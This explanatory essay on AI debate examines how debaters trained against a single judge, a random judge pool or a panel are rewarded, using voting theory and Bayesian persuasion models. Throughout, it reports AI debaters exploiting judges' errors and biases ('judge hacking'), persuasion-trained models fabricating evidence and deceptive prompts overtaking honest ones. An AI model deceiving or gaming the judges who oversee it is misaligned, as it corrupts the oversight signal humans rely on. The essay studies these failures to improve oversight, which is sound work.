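# Training AI debaters against a pool of judges instead of one judge

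## What changes when a debater faces a pool of judges instead of one?

AI debate is a method for training or overseeing AI systems. Two models take turns arguing for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person or a model weaker than the debaters, reads the transcript and picks the winner. In training, the winner receives a reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes similar arguments slightly more likely in later debates.

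Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way around a limit on human supervision. People can train a system by rating its answers, but only until the answers become too hard for them to judge. Debate is meant to make judging easier. In the paper's example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the last point still in dispute, instead of everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali. Irving et al. also showed that debate can settle every problem in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go, if the debaters play perfectly and the judge is idealised (any efficient algorithm).

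With human judges, the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. When the claim is false for a particular judge and question, the lying debater gets the reward. The training algorithm receives only the judge's verdicts, not the truth, so a debater can earn as much reward by exploiting a mistake the judge makes reliably as by making a good argument.

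A debater that wins by exploiting a judge's errors instead of by being right is judge hacking. "AI Safety via Debate" contains an example, in a small experiment where two players argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels, chosen by the players. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. But the judge's errors on random pixels had been fairly scattered, while the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The lying player could search through the judge's responses, and it found where the judge was easiest to fool. The rules probably helped the liar, because players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player couldn't point to the blank spot that rules out an 8.

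Rhetoric can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side's speeches used a rhetorical device aimed at a known bias: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy, or an early framing meant to anchor the reader. These devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four devices had a statistically clear effect on its own. The 8.6-point figure is not an estimate for rhetoric in general, because the researchers kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge. Nobody had trained the debaters to find these devices.

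Training can also make a model fabricate evidence more often. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found this with a single speaker, a model that played the prosecutor in historical London trials and earned reward only for shifting a juror's belief.

### One judge

A debater that always faces the same judge can fit its arguments to that judge. An argument chosen for one known judge, or for a group of judges who respond alike, is a tailored appeal. If the prompt describes the judge, the debater can use that description. It can also learn what works on the judge by playing thousands of debates and keeping the arguments that win. This requires no description and can happen without anyone noticing.

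Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested the first route in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each one repeatedly. They kept the 145 questions on which no model's answer changed with the wording. For each of these, they wrote a judge persona likely to disagree with the model's answer. If a model had put duty above retribution, for instance, they told it that its judge was a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice. They then told the model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked it to choose a side to defend.

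The models often switched to the side the persona would favour, but without a persona they rarely departed from their earlier view. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more when they had one.

The experiment clearly shows that models will tailor to a judge they are told about, but not that tailoring wins. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate, without the persona and with instructions to stay objective. All four models were more persuasive to it when they argued for the view they had started with, so a debater that switched sides to please the imaginary judge was probably hurting its chances with the real one. The real judge also had its own leanings, and across repeated debates on the same question it picked the same side about 85% of the time, whichever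 models were arguing. A debater that knew those leanings and could choose its side would have had a great deal to gain.

### Three things called "many judges"

The obvious response is to use more than one judge. That phrase covers several arrangements, and they reward different things.

One arrangement draws a single judge at random for each debate from a judge pool, which is the set of possible judges and the probability of drawing each kind. A minor real example is *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, which gives its AI judge a randomly chosen prompt on every call so that the model being trained cannot fit one fixed prompt. This adds fairly little variety, because the same model can be the judge under every prompt.

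A panel is several judges who decide the same debate together under a voting rule. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote of randomly chosen judges as one possible remedy for people's tendency to accept whatever fits their existing beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested panels on questions about little-known science and technology, and hid the judges' prior beliefs from the debaters. The accuracy of human panels under a simple vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, while the accuracy of people judging alone rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Panels of AI judges showed no significant gain from voting. Discussion among AI judges brought a significant gain only in seven-judge panels that mixed different models, where accuracy rose from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after the discussion.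 The debaters were not being trained, so these results don't show what debaters would learn from facing a panel.

A debater's incentives depend on whether one randomly drawn judge or a panel decides the debate. Suppose an argument convinces every judge of one type, which makes up 60% of the pool, and nobody else. With one randomly drawn judge, it wins 60% of debates. With a three-judge panel drawn from the same pool, it needs two votes and wins 64.8%. With 101 judges, it wins about 98%. A debater facing a large panel therefore loses little by ignoring the minority, whereas with a single random judge, every type it fails to convince lowers its win rate.

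Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. If many raters supplied the verdicts, this learned judge stands in for their pooled opinion. During training, however, the debater still faces a single judge, and it can learn that judge's responses as closely as any other single judge's. The model may also make some errors that none of the raters would make.

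*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) sampled one frozen judge model eight times per debate and averaged the votes. Averaging reduces the effect of verdicts that would have come out differently on another try. It doesn't add the variety of a pool, because a judge that overrates long answers will overrate them in all eight samples.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how strongly judges' errors correlate in juries drawn from a single model family: 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. By the standard formula, *n* votes with error correlation ρ carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. Eight votes are therefore worth about 1.05 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95, and about 1.4 at 0.68.

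### Arguing without knowing who is listening

Drawing the judge at random changes the debater's problem most directly. The debater knows the make-up of the pool, or learns it through reward, but doesn't know which judge will read this debate. It also gets no hints during the debate, because a judge who asked questions could reveal its identity, and the debater could then go back to tailoring its arguments to that judge.

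One judge from the pool decides each debate, and nothing in the debater's input reveals which judge it is, so the debater can't tailor its argument to different types of judge. Over thousands of debates, the average reward for a style of argument approaches its win rate across the whole pool. Training therefore favours the style with the highest average, and the debater doesn't need to know anything about how the judges differ to learn it.

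Take a debate over whether a city should ban cars from its centre, with the debater arguing for the ban. Suppose half the judges in the pool care mainly about local trade, three in ten about health, and two in ten about whether people who can't walk far will still be able to get in. The debater has roughly four options:

- A majority appeal builds on what the largest type cares about, at some cost with the others: "What counts is trade, and the ban will fill the shops, however much the people who have to park further out may grumble."
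- A hedged appeal gives each type something to accept: "The ban means busier shops, cleaner air outside the schools, and permits for anyone who can't walk far."
- An appeal to a shared weakness exploits an error that most types make, so the debater needn't know the judge: "Every serious multimodal access framework identifies vehicular exclusion as the optimal intervention."
- A general argument persuades most types for the same reason: "A lane of buses carries more people than a lane of cars, so after the ban more people can reach the centre, not fewer."

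The hedged appeal and the general argument can look alike because both may do well with every judge, but deleting a clause can tell them apart. Without the words about clean air, the hedged appeal loses the health-minded judges but keeps the rest. The bus argument has no clause aimed at one type of judge, and if it's wrong (say the city has no buses to spare), it fails with all of them.

It's harder to tell the general argument from the shared weakness, because both work on most judges, each for a single reason, and they earn equal reward if they win equally often. They differ in whether that reason has anything to do with the answer. One check is whether the other side could use the same device. An opponent of the ban could reuse the sentence about multimodal frameworks after changing two or three words, but couldn't do that with the bus argument. Liu and colleagues designed their experiment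 this way, giving each rhetorical device to the right side in some debates and to the wrong side in others. A debater in training gets no such check, because its only feedback is who won.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained two debaters against a deliberately varied pool of judges and compared them with debaters trained on one judge.

The closest study to this setup has a single speaker and no opponent. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historical criminal court. In one condition, the simulated listeners all revised their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In the other, the listeners were a mixture of types that departed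 from the rule in different ways. The paper's catalogue of types includes listeners who stay too close to their starting view and listeners who overreact to each new fact. Prosecutors trained on the mixture shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more on average than those trained on the Bayesian listeners, including when the listener was GPT-5-mini.

Based on case studies, Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to habits such as stressing causal links, anticipating counterarguments and handling weak evidence more carefully. These habits may reflect a move towards general arguments. But their catalogue also includes a type of listener who gives too much weight to evidence that forms a coherent causal story. If that type was in the training mixture, stressing causal links could be partly a way of exploiting it. The size of the belief change doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

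## Which argument wins most often when the judge is unknown?

Whether a debater should court the largest judge type, hedge or argue generally depends on how common each type is and how often each argument persuades it. Write pⱼ for the share of the pool that belongs to type j, and wⱼ(a) for the chance that a judge of that type picks the debater who uses argument a. The debater's win rate with that argument is then

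W(a) = Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ(a)

where Σⱼ means adding up over all the types. The best argument is the one with the highest W(a), at least under ordinary training, which rewards the average and not the result with the worst-served type.

### A pool with two types

In an invented example, 60% of the judges in a pool are type A and 40% are type B. A majority appeal wins 80% of debates with A judges and 30% with B judges. A hedged appeal wins 62% with either type, and a general argument wins 65% with either type. Averaged over the pool, the majority appeal wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of debates, the hedged appeal 62% and the general argument 65%.

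The majority appeal comes last, even though A judges make up 60% of the pool. Compared with the general argument, it wins 15 more debates in every hundred with A judges and 35 fewer with B judges. It therefore beats the general argument only when the ratio of A judges to B judges is greater than 35 to 15, or when A judges make up more than 70% of the pool. To beat the hedged appeal, it needs more than 64%. These thresholds depend heavily on how often B judges accept the majority appeal. If they accepted it 0.45 of the time instead of 0.30, it would average 0.66 and be the best choice even with A judges at 60%.

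A debater who knew the judge's type could do better than any of these. If an equally good appeal to B judges existed, the debater could use whichever appeal fitted and win with probability 0.80 whichever type it faced, 15 points more than it can manage without knowing the type. Guessing wouldn't close that gap, because the B appeal would average only 0.50 across the pool, and picking one of the two appeals at random would average between 0.50 and 0.60. Against an opponent who doesn't adapt, a random mixture never wins more often than the best argument in it.

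The general argument wins here only because of the assumed numbers. An appeal to a shared weakness would beat it if it had a 0.66 chance of winning with both types of judge. A debater defending the wrong answer may also have no general argument with a 0.65 chance of winning, in which case hedging is its best option.

### A panel can change the order

If three judges decide each debate by majority vote, and every panel has two A judges and one B judge, the order reverses and the majority appeal wins more often. It wins when both A judges accept it (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or when the B judge and only one A judge do (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.096), for a total probability of 0.736. The general argument wins with probability 0.718, although it gets slightly more votes on average (1.95 against 1.90). If the panel has to be unanimous, the general argument is ahead again, because the majority appeal then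 can't win without the B judge's vote.

| | One random judge | Fixed panel, majority | Fixed panel, unanimous | Randomly drawn panel, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority appeal | 0.600 | 0.736 | 0.192 | 0.648 |
| Hedged appeal | 0.620 | 0.677 | 0.238 | 0.677 |
| General argument | 0.650 | 0.718 | 0.275 | 0.718 |

Under majority rule, one judge's vote changes the verdict only when the other two disagree. With the majority appeal, the B judge's vote matters 32% of the time, because that is how often the two A judges disagree. Each A judge's vote matters 62% of the time, because the other A judge and the B judge usually disagree. Making the argument slightly more convincing to an A judge therefore raises the chance of winning nearly twice as much as doing the same for the B judge.

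*On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* (Hoeffding, 1956) proves a closely related theorem. For a given average chance of success, the number of successes is least likely to fall in a range that includes the expected number when every trial has the same chance. Kanazawa (1998) applied this to majority votes in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. If *n* judges have an average chance of at least 1/2 + 1/(2*n*) of voting a certain way, a majority for it is more likely when their individual chances differ than when they are equal. Kanazawa counted a correct vote as a success, so the result favoured diverse juries. If a success is instead a vote for the debater, the result implies that a debater facing three judges can win more often by thoroughly persuading two and giving up on the third than by persuading all three equally, for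 the same average chance of a vote.

For three judges, the theorem requires an average acceptance chance of at least 0.667. The majority appeal averages only 0.633 on the fixed panel, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a direct calculation gives a result in the same direction. The majority appeal has a 0.736 chance of winning a majority vote on the fixed panel, compared with 0.695 if each of the three judges had a 0.633 chance of accepting it.

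Drawing the judges independently removes the reversal. Each judge drawn then accepts argument a with the same probability W(a), and at least two out of three accept it with probability 3W² − 2W³, which rises with W. The chance of winning also rises with W under any other rule that requires a set number of votes, so the argument most likely to win with one random judge is also most likely to win with a panel drawn this way.

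The general argument leads the majority appeal by 5 points with one judge, 7 with three and about 2 with 101, so the size of the panel changes the margin but not which argument leads.

One caveat is that W(a) has to be similar across questions. An argument that wins every time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest averages 0.65 with one judge. With a randomly drawn panel of three, its average falls to 0.608, which is lower than the hedged appeal's.

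Quotas can therefore backfire. In this example, giving every panel two A judges and one B judge to make it representative gives debaters a reason to ignore the B judges. They wouldn't have that reason if panels were picked at random.

### Persuadable judges count for more

Training changes a debater's arguments in small steps, so what matters at each step is how much a small improvement with one type adds to the overall win rate. Suppose an argument has a score sⱼ with type j, and the chance of acceptance follows the logistic curve wⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−sⱼ)). A score of 0 gives an even chance. As the score climbs above 0, each further increase adds less. The slope of the curve at any point is wⱼ(1 − wⱼ), so small changes Δsⱼ in the scores change the win rate by approximately

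ΔW ≈ Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ(1 − wⱼ) Δsⱼ

The weight on each type is its share of the pool multiplied by wⱼ(1 − wⱼ). This second factor is largest when the type is evenly split and close to zero when its verdict is nearly certain.

Suppose 70% of the judges accept the debater's case with probability 0.95, and the other 30% accept it with probability 0.50. The large type gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.033, and the small type gets 0.3 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.075. Raising the score by 0.1 with the large type adds about 0.3 percentage points to the win rate, while the same rise with the small type adds about 0.75.

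These weights appear in the training algorithm's average update, although the algorithm never calculates them. They appear because better wording earns extra reward only when it changes a verdict, and few of the large type's verdicts are left to change.

With these weights, the debater gains by giving up as much as 2.2 units of score with the large type for one unit with the small type. But the weights change as it makes this trade. Once the large type's acceptance has fallen to about 0.88, with the small type's still near 0.50, the two weights are equal, so the debater never neglects the large type for long. A type that is very unlikely to accept the argument also gets little weight. If the small type's acceptance were 0.05 instead of 0.50, its weight would be 0.014, less than half that of the large type.

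Economists found the same pattern in elections. Lindbeck and Weibull's *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (1987) models two parties that promise transfers to groups of voters and have to balance the budget. The parties know how much voters value money, but can only put probabilities on how much each voter likes either party for other reasons. In equilibrium, both parties promise the same transfers, and if voters value money alike, the groups with the weakest party loyalties (the swing voters) get the most. If poorer voters lean towards one party and richer voters towards the other, middle-income voters can end up with the highest net income. When the uncertainty about voters is logistic, the weight on each voter is again w(1 − w).

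Group size matters in debate but cancels out in the election model. A transfer to a larger group costs more because there are more people to pay, so in that model only persuadability affects how much each member gets. A sentence takes up the same room in a speech however many judges care about it, so a debater gains more by appealing to a common type of judge than to a rare one that is equally persuadable.

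Lindbeck and Weibull also compared parties that maximise expected votes with parties that maximise their chance of winning. If the parties are equally popular, the two aims lead to approximately the same equilibrium conditions in a large electorate. If one party is ahead, maximising the chance of winning shifts both parties' promises towards the leading party's supporters. This happens for the same reason that A judges mattered more on the fixed panel. A vote changes the result only when the other votes tie, and a tie is more likely when the voter left out supports the leading party.

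### An opponent who learns from the same judges

In debate training, the opponent also adapts. Each verdict depends on both arguments, so wⱼ(a) becomes wⱼ(a, b), where b is the opponent's argument. One debater tries to raise W(a, b) and the other tries to lower it. A pair of arguments is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither debater could win more often by changing only its own argument.

A toy model shows when to expect a stable pair. Give each debater 150 words, the limit per speech that Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) set in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, and let it divide them among the concerns of the different judge types. A judge with no prior leaning picks each debater with a chance equal to that debater's share of the words on the judge's concern, so spending twice as many as the opponent gives a two-in-three chance. (This is still the logistic judge.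 The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two word counts.)

The model has exactly one stable pair, in which both debaters divide their words in proportion to the sizes of the types. In the car-ban debate, where 50% of judges are trade-minded, 30% health-minded and 20% access-minded, each debater spends 75, 45 and 30 words on the three concerns. If some types lean towards one side beforehand, both debaters instead divide their words in proportion to pⱼ wⱼ(1 − wⱼ), where wⱼ is now the leaning of type j. In the pool where 70% lean heavily towards one debater and 30% are evenly split, each debater, even the favoured one, spends about 104 of its 150 words on the 30%. They divide their words the same way because w(1 − w) has the same value for both.

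The pair is stable because judges are uncertain and each extra word on the same concern adds less than the one before. Lindbeck and Weibull similarly prove that, in their election model, an equilibrium exists if the parties are uncertain enough about voters. The faster extra money loses its value to voters, the less uncertainty is needed.

Without the uncertainty, every split of words can be beaten. Suppose each type picks whoever gave its concern more words, and the types now make up 45%, 30% and 25% of the pool. Whatever split one debater chooses, the other can copy it, take a few words from one concern, and spread them over the other two. That wins both of those types, and any two types make up more than half the pool.

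### When majorities go in circles

The same thing can happen when debaters choose among a few complete arguments. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a population of three types that fits the car-ban debate well. Assume that both sides can build a case on trade, health or access, and that each judge picks the debater whose argument ranks higher with that judge:

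| Judges | Share | Ranking of the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-minded | 45% | trade, health, access |
| Health-minded | 30% | health, access, trade |
| Access-minded | 25% | access, trade, health |

The trade argument beats the health argument with 70% of the judges, health beats access with 75%, and access beats trade with 55%. Each judge's ranking is consistent, but the pool's majority preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, and with these rankings it occurs whenever each of the three types of judge makes up less than half of the pool.

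An opponent can beat any single argument more than half the time, but a debater who uses trade in 50% of debates, access in 40% and health in 10% wins half of its debates whatever the opponent does. These frequencies don't follow the sizes of the judge types, since health is the favourite of the second-largest type but gets the least use. Health is useful only against access, and a little of it is enough to deter the opponent from using access, which beats trade by only 55 to 45.

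The cycle would end if the trade-minded judges reached half the pool, because nothing could then beat the trade argument. It would also end if a debater found an argument that beats all three, even if only by 55 to 45, and used it every time. That could be a good general argument or a good appeal to a weakness the judges share.

The mixture is the best strategy when both debaters commit at the same time. Pásztor and colleagues study the case where one side argues first and the other sees that argument before replying. The first side then gains nothing by randomising and should pick the argument that does best against its strongest reply. In the example, that is the trade argument, which wins 45% against the best reply, so the second speaker has a 10-point advantage. The advantage is probably smaller in a debate with several turns each, since both sides get to reply.

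### Whether training would find the mixture

In theory, training two debaters against each other can find the mixture. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) treat debate as mostly a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players in such a game learn well enough that neither could have done much better with one fixed strategy throughout, their average play approaches an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues stress that some randomness helps. A debater who always plays the exact best reply to the opponent's past arguments is predictable, and two such debaters in the car-ban example could cycle through the same arguments indefinitely.

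In one experiment, GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading-comprehension questions and judged the debates. Adding noise to both the debaters' wording and the rewards they saw raised the share of correct verdicts (p = 0.045, one-tailed). The experiment didn't train the debaters, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a related result for a single model that plays against itself. They look for the minimax winner, a mixture of policies that wins at least half the time against any alternative. A minimax winner always exists, and if a single scoring of the options explains all the preferences, it is the policy that scores highest. The proof relies on the game being symmetric. A debate isn't symmetric if one answer is easier to defend, but it becomes symmetric if the debaters swap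 sides and training averages the results. Reedi and colleagues swapped sides and averaged in this way when they measured win rates.

Both theorems concern the average of all the strategies played during training, not the last one. If the pool has a cycle, the final model might favour access only because of when training stopped. More training wouldn't necessarily change this, and two runs that both worked correctly could produce final models that favour different arguments.

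A reward model that scores each speech separately can't represent a cycle, because scores always put the speeches in a single order. Swamy and colleagues built a task with cyclic preferences by pooling groups of raters, and the version trained on a scoring model always settled on a single behaviour. In Pásztor and colleagues' three-type example, the option with the top score depends on which comparisons are in the data. A judge that reads both speeches together can represent a cycle.

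Ratings can hide cycles in the same way. Reedi and colleagues evolved debate prompts in seven families, including rationality, authority and deception, by having them compete before one judge model. They ranked the prompts by Elo, the chess rating system, which gives each competitor a single number. In one run, the rationality prompts led early, and the deception prompts overtook them in the last two of 20 generations. Elo ratings alone can't show whether deception had become the stronger approach overall or was strong mainly against the prompts that were common by then.

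It isn't clear how often real arguments form cycles. Pásztor and colleagues cite studies that found cycles in human feedback and in ratings by language models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split preferences into a part that fits a single ranking and a cyclic part. Their model beat both a plain scoring model and an earlier cyclic one on a standard test of reward models. They highlight only one gain, 1.23% for a small model, and their method did particularly well on questions with tied answers, so cycles may not explain much of the improvement. This work studied preferences between chatbot responses, and cycles could be more or less common among debate speeches.

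### Why debaters don't simply aim for the middle judge

The best-known result about competing for votes is the median voter theorem. If opinions lie along a single line and everyone votes for the nearer of two candidates, the middle voter's position beats every other position. Two candidates who care only about winning will both move there. The same reasoning would apply to two debaters and the middle judge if the judges' opinions lay along a single line and each judge chose the nearer argument.

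But judges who disagree about whether trade, health or access matters most don't lie along a single line. Lindbeck and Weibull set the theorem aside for the same reason, because dividing a budget among *m* groups is a choice in *m* − 1 dimensions. With two or more dimensions, usually no position beats all the others, so the cycles return.

Candidates can also choose what they stand for, whereas whoever sets up a debate usually assigns each debater an answer. A debater told to defend the car ban can't switch to defending a ban on Sundays only, but it can describe the ban as a modest step or a sweeping one. If judges differed only in how much change they would accept, both debaters would probably tailor their descriptions to the middle judge while still defending opposite answers.

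Letting debaters choose their answers would make debate more like an election, but it could also remove the disagreement. Both parties in Lindbeck and Weibull's model end up with the same policy. If two debaters similarly chose the same answer, the judge would have nothing to decide.

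## What can a message heard by every kind of judge achieve?

The examples so far assumed how often each judge type accepts each argument. Economists who study persuasion instead work out how often listeners will say yes from what the speaker knows and what the listeners want.

The standard model comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A sender wants a receiver to take some action, and whether the action is good for the receiver depends on a fact about the world (the state). Before learning the state, the sender commits to a rule for which message to send in each state. The receiver knows this rule, sees the message, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the action that looks best for itself.

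In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, and so convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The judge would convict nobody without an investigation and 30% of defendants with a perfect one. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, so an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the investigation works and nobody has lied, so the prosecutor's gain comes entirely from choosing what the judge won't find out.

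This model also covers a judge of unknown type. Sapiro-Gheiler (2023), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences*, points out that one receiver whose type the sender doesn't know is equivalent to a population that the sender addresses publicly. The chance of persuading the one receiver equals the share of the population that the message persuades. A debater facing a randomly drawn judge therefore has the same problem as a politician who gives one speech to everybody and wants as many votes as possible.

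### Ruling out one false answer

Duboscq and de Gournay (2025), in *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion*, work through a small case with three voters and three equally likely states, A, B and C. The first voter gains 1.1 from voting Yes in state A and loses 1 from voting Yes in B or C. The second voter has the same payoffs with B as the good state, and the third with C. Every voter gets 0 from voting No.

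With no message, each voter expects (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.3 from a Yes, so all three vote No. Revealing the state doesn't help the sender much either, because only one voter then votes Yes.

But the sender can tell part of the truth. In a very similar example, *Persuading Voters* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2019) has the sender pick one of the two false states at random and say that it's false. If the message is "not C", then A and B are equally likely, and the first two voters each expect (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05 from a Yes. They vote Yes and the third votes No, so the proposal passes 2 to 1, as it does in every state. Although the message is always true, one of the two Yes voters always turns out to have been wrong.

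A judge drawn at random from the three would accept only two times in three. No public message can do better, because each judge accepts only if the probability of that judge's own state is at least 1/2.1, or about 0.476, and three such probabilities would add up to more than 1.

If the sender knew which voter was judging, it could do slightly better. For the first voter, it would recommend Yes whenever the state was A and 55% of the time otherwise. The voter would then accept 70% of the time. So hiding the judge's identity lowers this sender's acceptance rate by only about 3 percentage points.

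### When only private messages can win

Hiding the judge can cost far more than that. Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, describe an election with seven voters, in which the sender's candidate needs four votes. The table gives what each voter gains or loses if the candidate wins their vote:

| Voters | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
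| 3 and 4 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| 5 and 6 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| 7 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Suppose the sender can write to each voter privately. In every state, three voters gain from the candidate, and the sender recommends the candidate to those three and to one of the other four, picked at random. Voter 1 gets the recommendation every time the state is A and a quarter of the time when it's B or C. After receiving it, voter 1 should give A a probability of 2/3, so the expected gain is 2/3 × 0.5 − 1/3 × 1 = 0. Voter 1 then votes for the candidate, because the model breaks ties in the sender's favour. The candidate gets exactly four votes every time.

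The candidate never wins with a public message. Voters 1 and 2 need A to have a probability of at least 2/3, and voters 3 and 4 need the same of B. These conditions can't both hold at once, so a public message wins at most three votes, from one pair and voter 7. The private scheme works because it misleads one voter at a time and varies which voter it misleads, so each voter still has reason to follow the recommendation.

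Most of the gap between certain victory with private messages and certain defeat with public ones comes from the majority rule. If one of the seven voters decided alone, the best private scheme would win 4/7 of the time (57%) and the best public one 3/7 (43%). In AI debate, the closest thing to a private message is an appeal tailored to a known judge. Members of a panel normally all read the same transcript, so debaters couldn't use the private scheme even if they knew every member.

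Public messages are also harder to design than private ones. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fixed fraction of the best possible result from a public message in such elections, while the best private scheme is easy to compute. This result is about the hardest cases with many voters and states, but it suggests that a debater trained on a large and varied pool could fall well short of the best public argument.

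### How much a sender can lose by not knowing the receiver

*Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) studies a sender who doesn't know the preferences of its single receiver. The sender's regret is the chance of success it would have had if it had known those preferences, minus its actual chance. The sender picks the rule that minimizes its largest possible regret.

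With two states, the answer is exactly 1/2. The prosecutor could achieve it with two equally frequent messages, one putting the chance of guilt at 0 and the other at 60%. Any receiver who would accept at some belief between 0 and 60% will also accept at 0 or at 60%, so the prosecutor succeeds at least half the time. A receiver who needs more than 60% would accept less than half the time even if the prosecutor knew everything about them.

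The regret gets much worse with more states. For *n* states it is at least 1 − 2/√*n*, which is 0.8 for 100 states. In the proof, most states are mildly bad for the receiver, a few are disastrous, and one is good enough to make up for all the mildly bad ones. A sender who knows which state is the good one can group it with the mildly bad ones, and the receiver nearly always accepts. A sender who doesn't know almost always leaves the good state out of the group or includes a disastrous one.

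In the proof, the receiver's preferences come at random from a known distribution, which is equivalent to a pool of judges. So even a debater who knew the pool's exact make-up could lose nearly everything by not knowing which judge it faced. This result holds with one judge and no majority rule.

However, Babichenko and colleagues show that if all receivers rank the states in the same order, the regret is at most 1/*e* (about 0.37), no matter how many states there are. A lenient judge and a strict judge meet this condition, for example, because both become more willing to convict as guilt becomes more likely, and differ only in how likely it must be. The sender achieves this bound by picking a cutoff at random and revealing only whether the state is above it. The regret is even smaller if the best state is likely to begin with (about 0.09 when its probability is 0.9).

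For debate, this distinction probably matters more than the exact numbers. Judges who disagree about how strong the evidence has to be are much less of a problem for a debater than judges who disagree about which side it supports. In the car-ban debate, nearly everyone would count better access to the centre in the ban's favour, but a rise in rents would please judges who own property there and put off judges who rent.

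Sapiro-Gheiler's sender is more cautious and maximises its success in the worst case. It knows the average threshold in the population but not how thresholds vary around it. In the prosecutor's case, if the average threshold is 50%, the best rule clears 40% of defendants outright and spreads the rest evenly over every level of suspicion from 0 to 100%. This rule wins 30% of the time in any population with that average.

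That's half of what the original investigation achieves when every judge's threshold is exactly 50%. But the original investigation can do much worse when thresholds vary, even if they still average 50%. If nine judges in ten require 55% and one in ten requires 5%, it wins just 6% of the time. A prosecutor who knew this mix of thresholds could make the evidence slightly stronger and win about 55% of the time.

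Small errors about receivers needn't do this much harm if the sender allows for them. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that slight uncertainty about a receiver's preferences almost never makes the sender much worse off, whether the sender guards against the worst case or minimises regret. If the judge's threshold might be anywhere from 49% to 51%, the prosecutor can aim for 51% and still win 59% of the time.

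The exceptions involve ties. In one example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and a recruiter values a qualified candidate about equally on a short or a long contract. The candidate values the long contract at 1 and the short one at 0.1. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent between the contracts and breaks the tie in the candidate's favour, the candidate can expect 0.5. If the recruiter slightly prefers short contracts, the candidate can expect less than 0.1.

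Training rewards the average, so a debater has no reason to be this cautious about its training pool. The 6% case is more like what could happen with a held-out judge, when a debater has learned to give the training judges only as much as they need.

### How a second audience affects honesty

In all of these models, the sender sticks to its rule. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) drop that assumption in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. Their speaker knows the state and can say anything without a direct penalty, and listeners can't check what it says. They believe a claim only if the speaker has no reason to lie.

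Suppose a speaker sees a coin toss and announces heads or tails, and two listeners then bet on the result. The speaker earns 10 points if the first listener bets correctly and 15 if the second bets wrongly. Alone with the first listener, the speaker does best by telling the truth. In public, if both listeners believe the announcement, the truth earns 10 and a lie earns 15, so neither listener should believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. If the first listener's correct bet is worth 25 instead, the speaker does better by telling the truth in public, so the second listener can trust the announcement too, which is called one-sided discipline.

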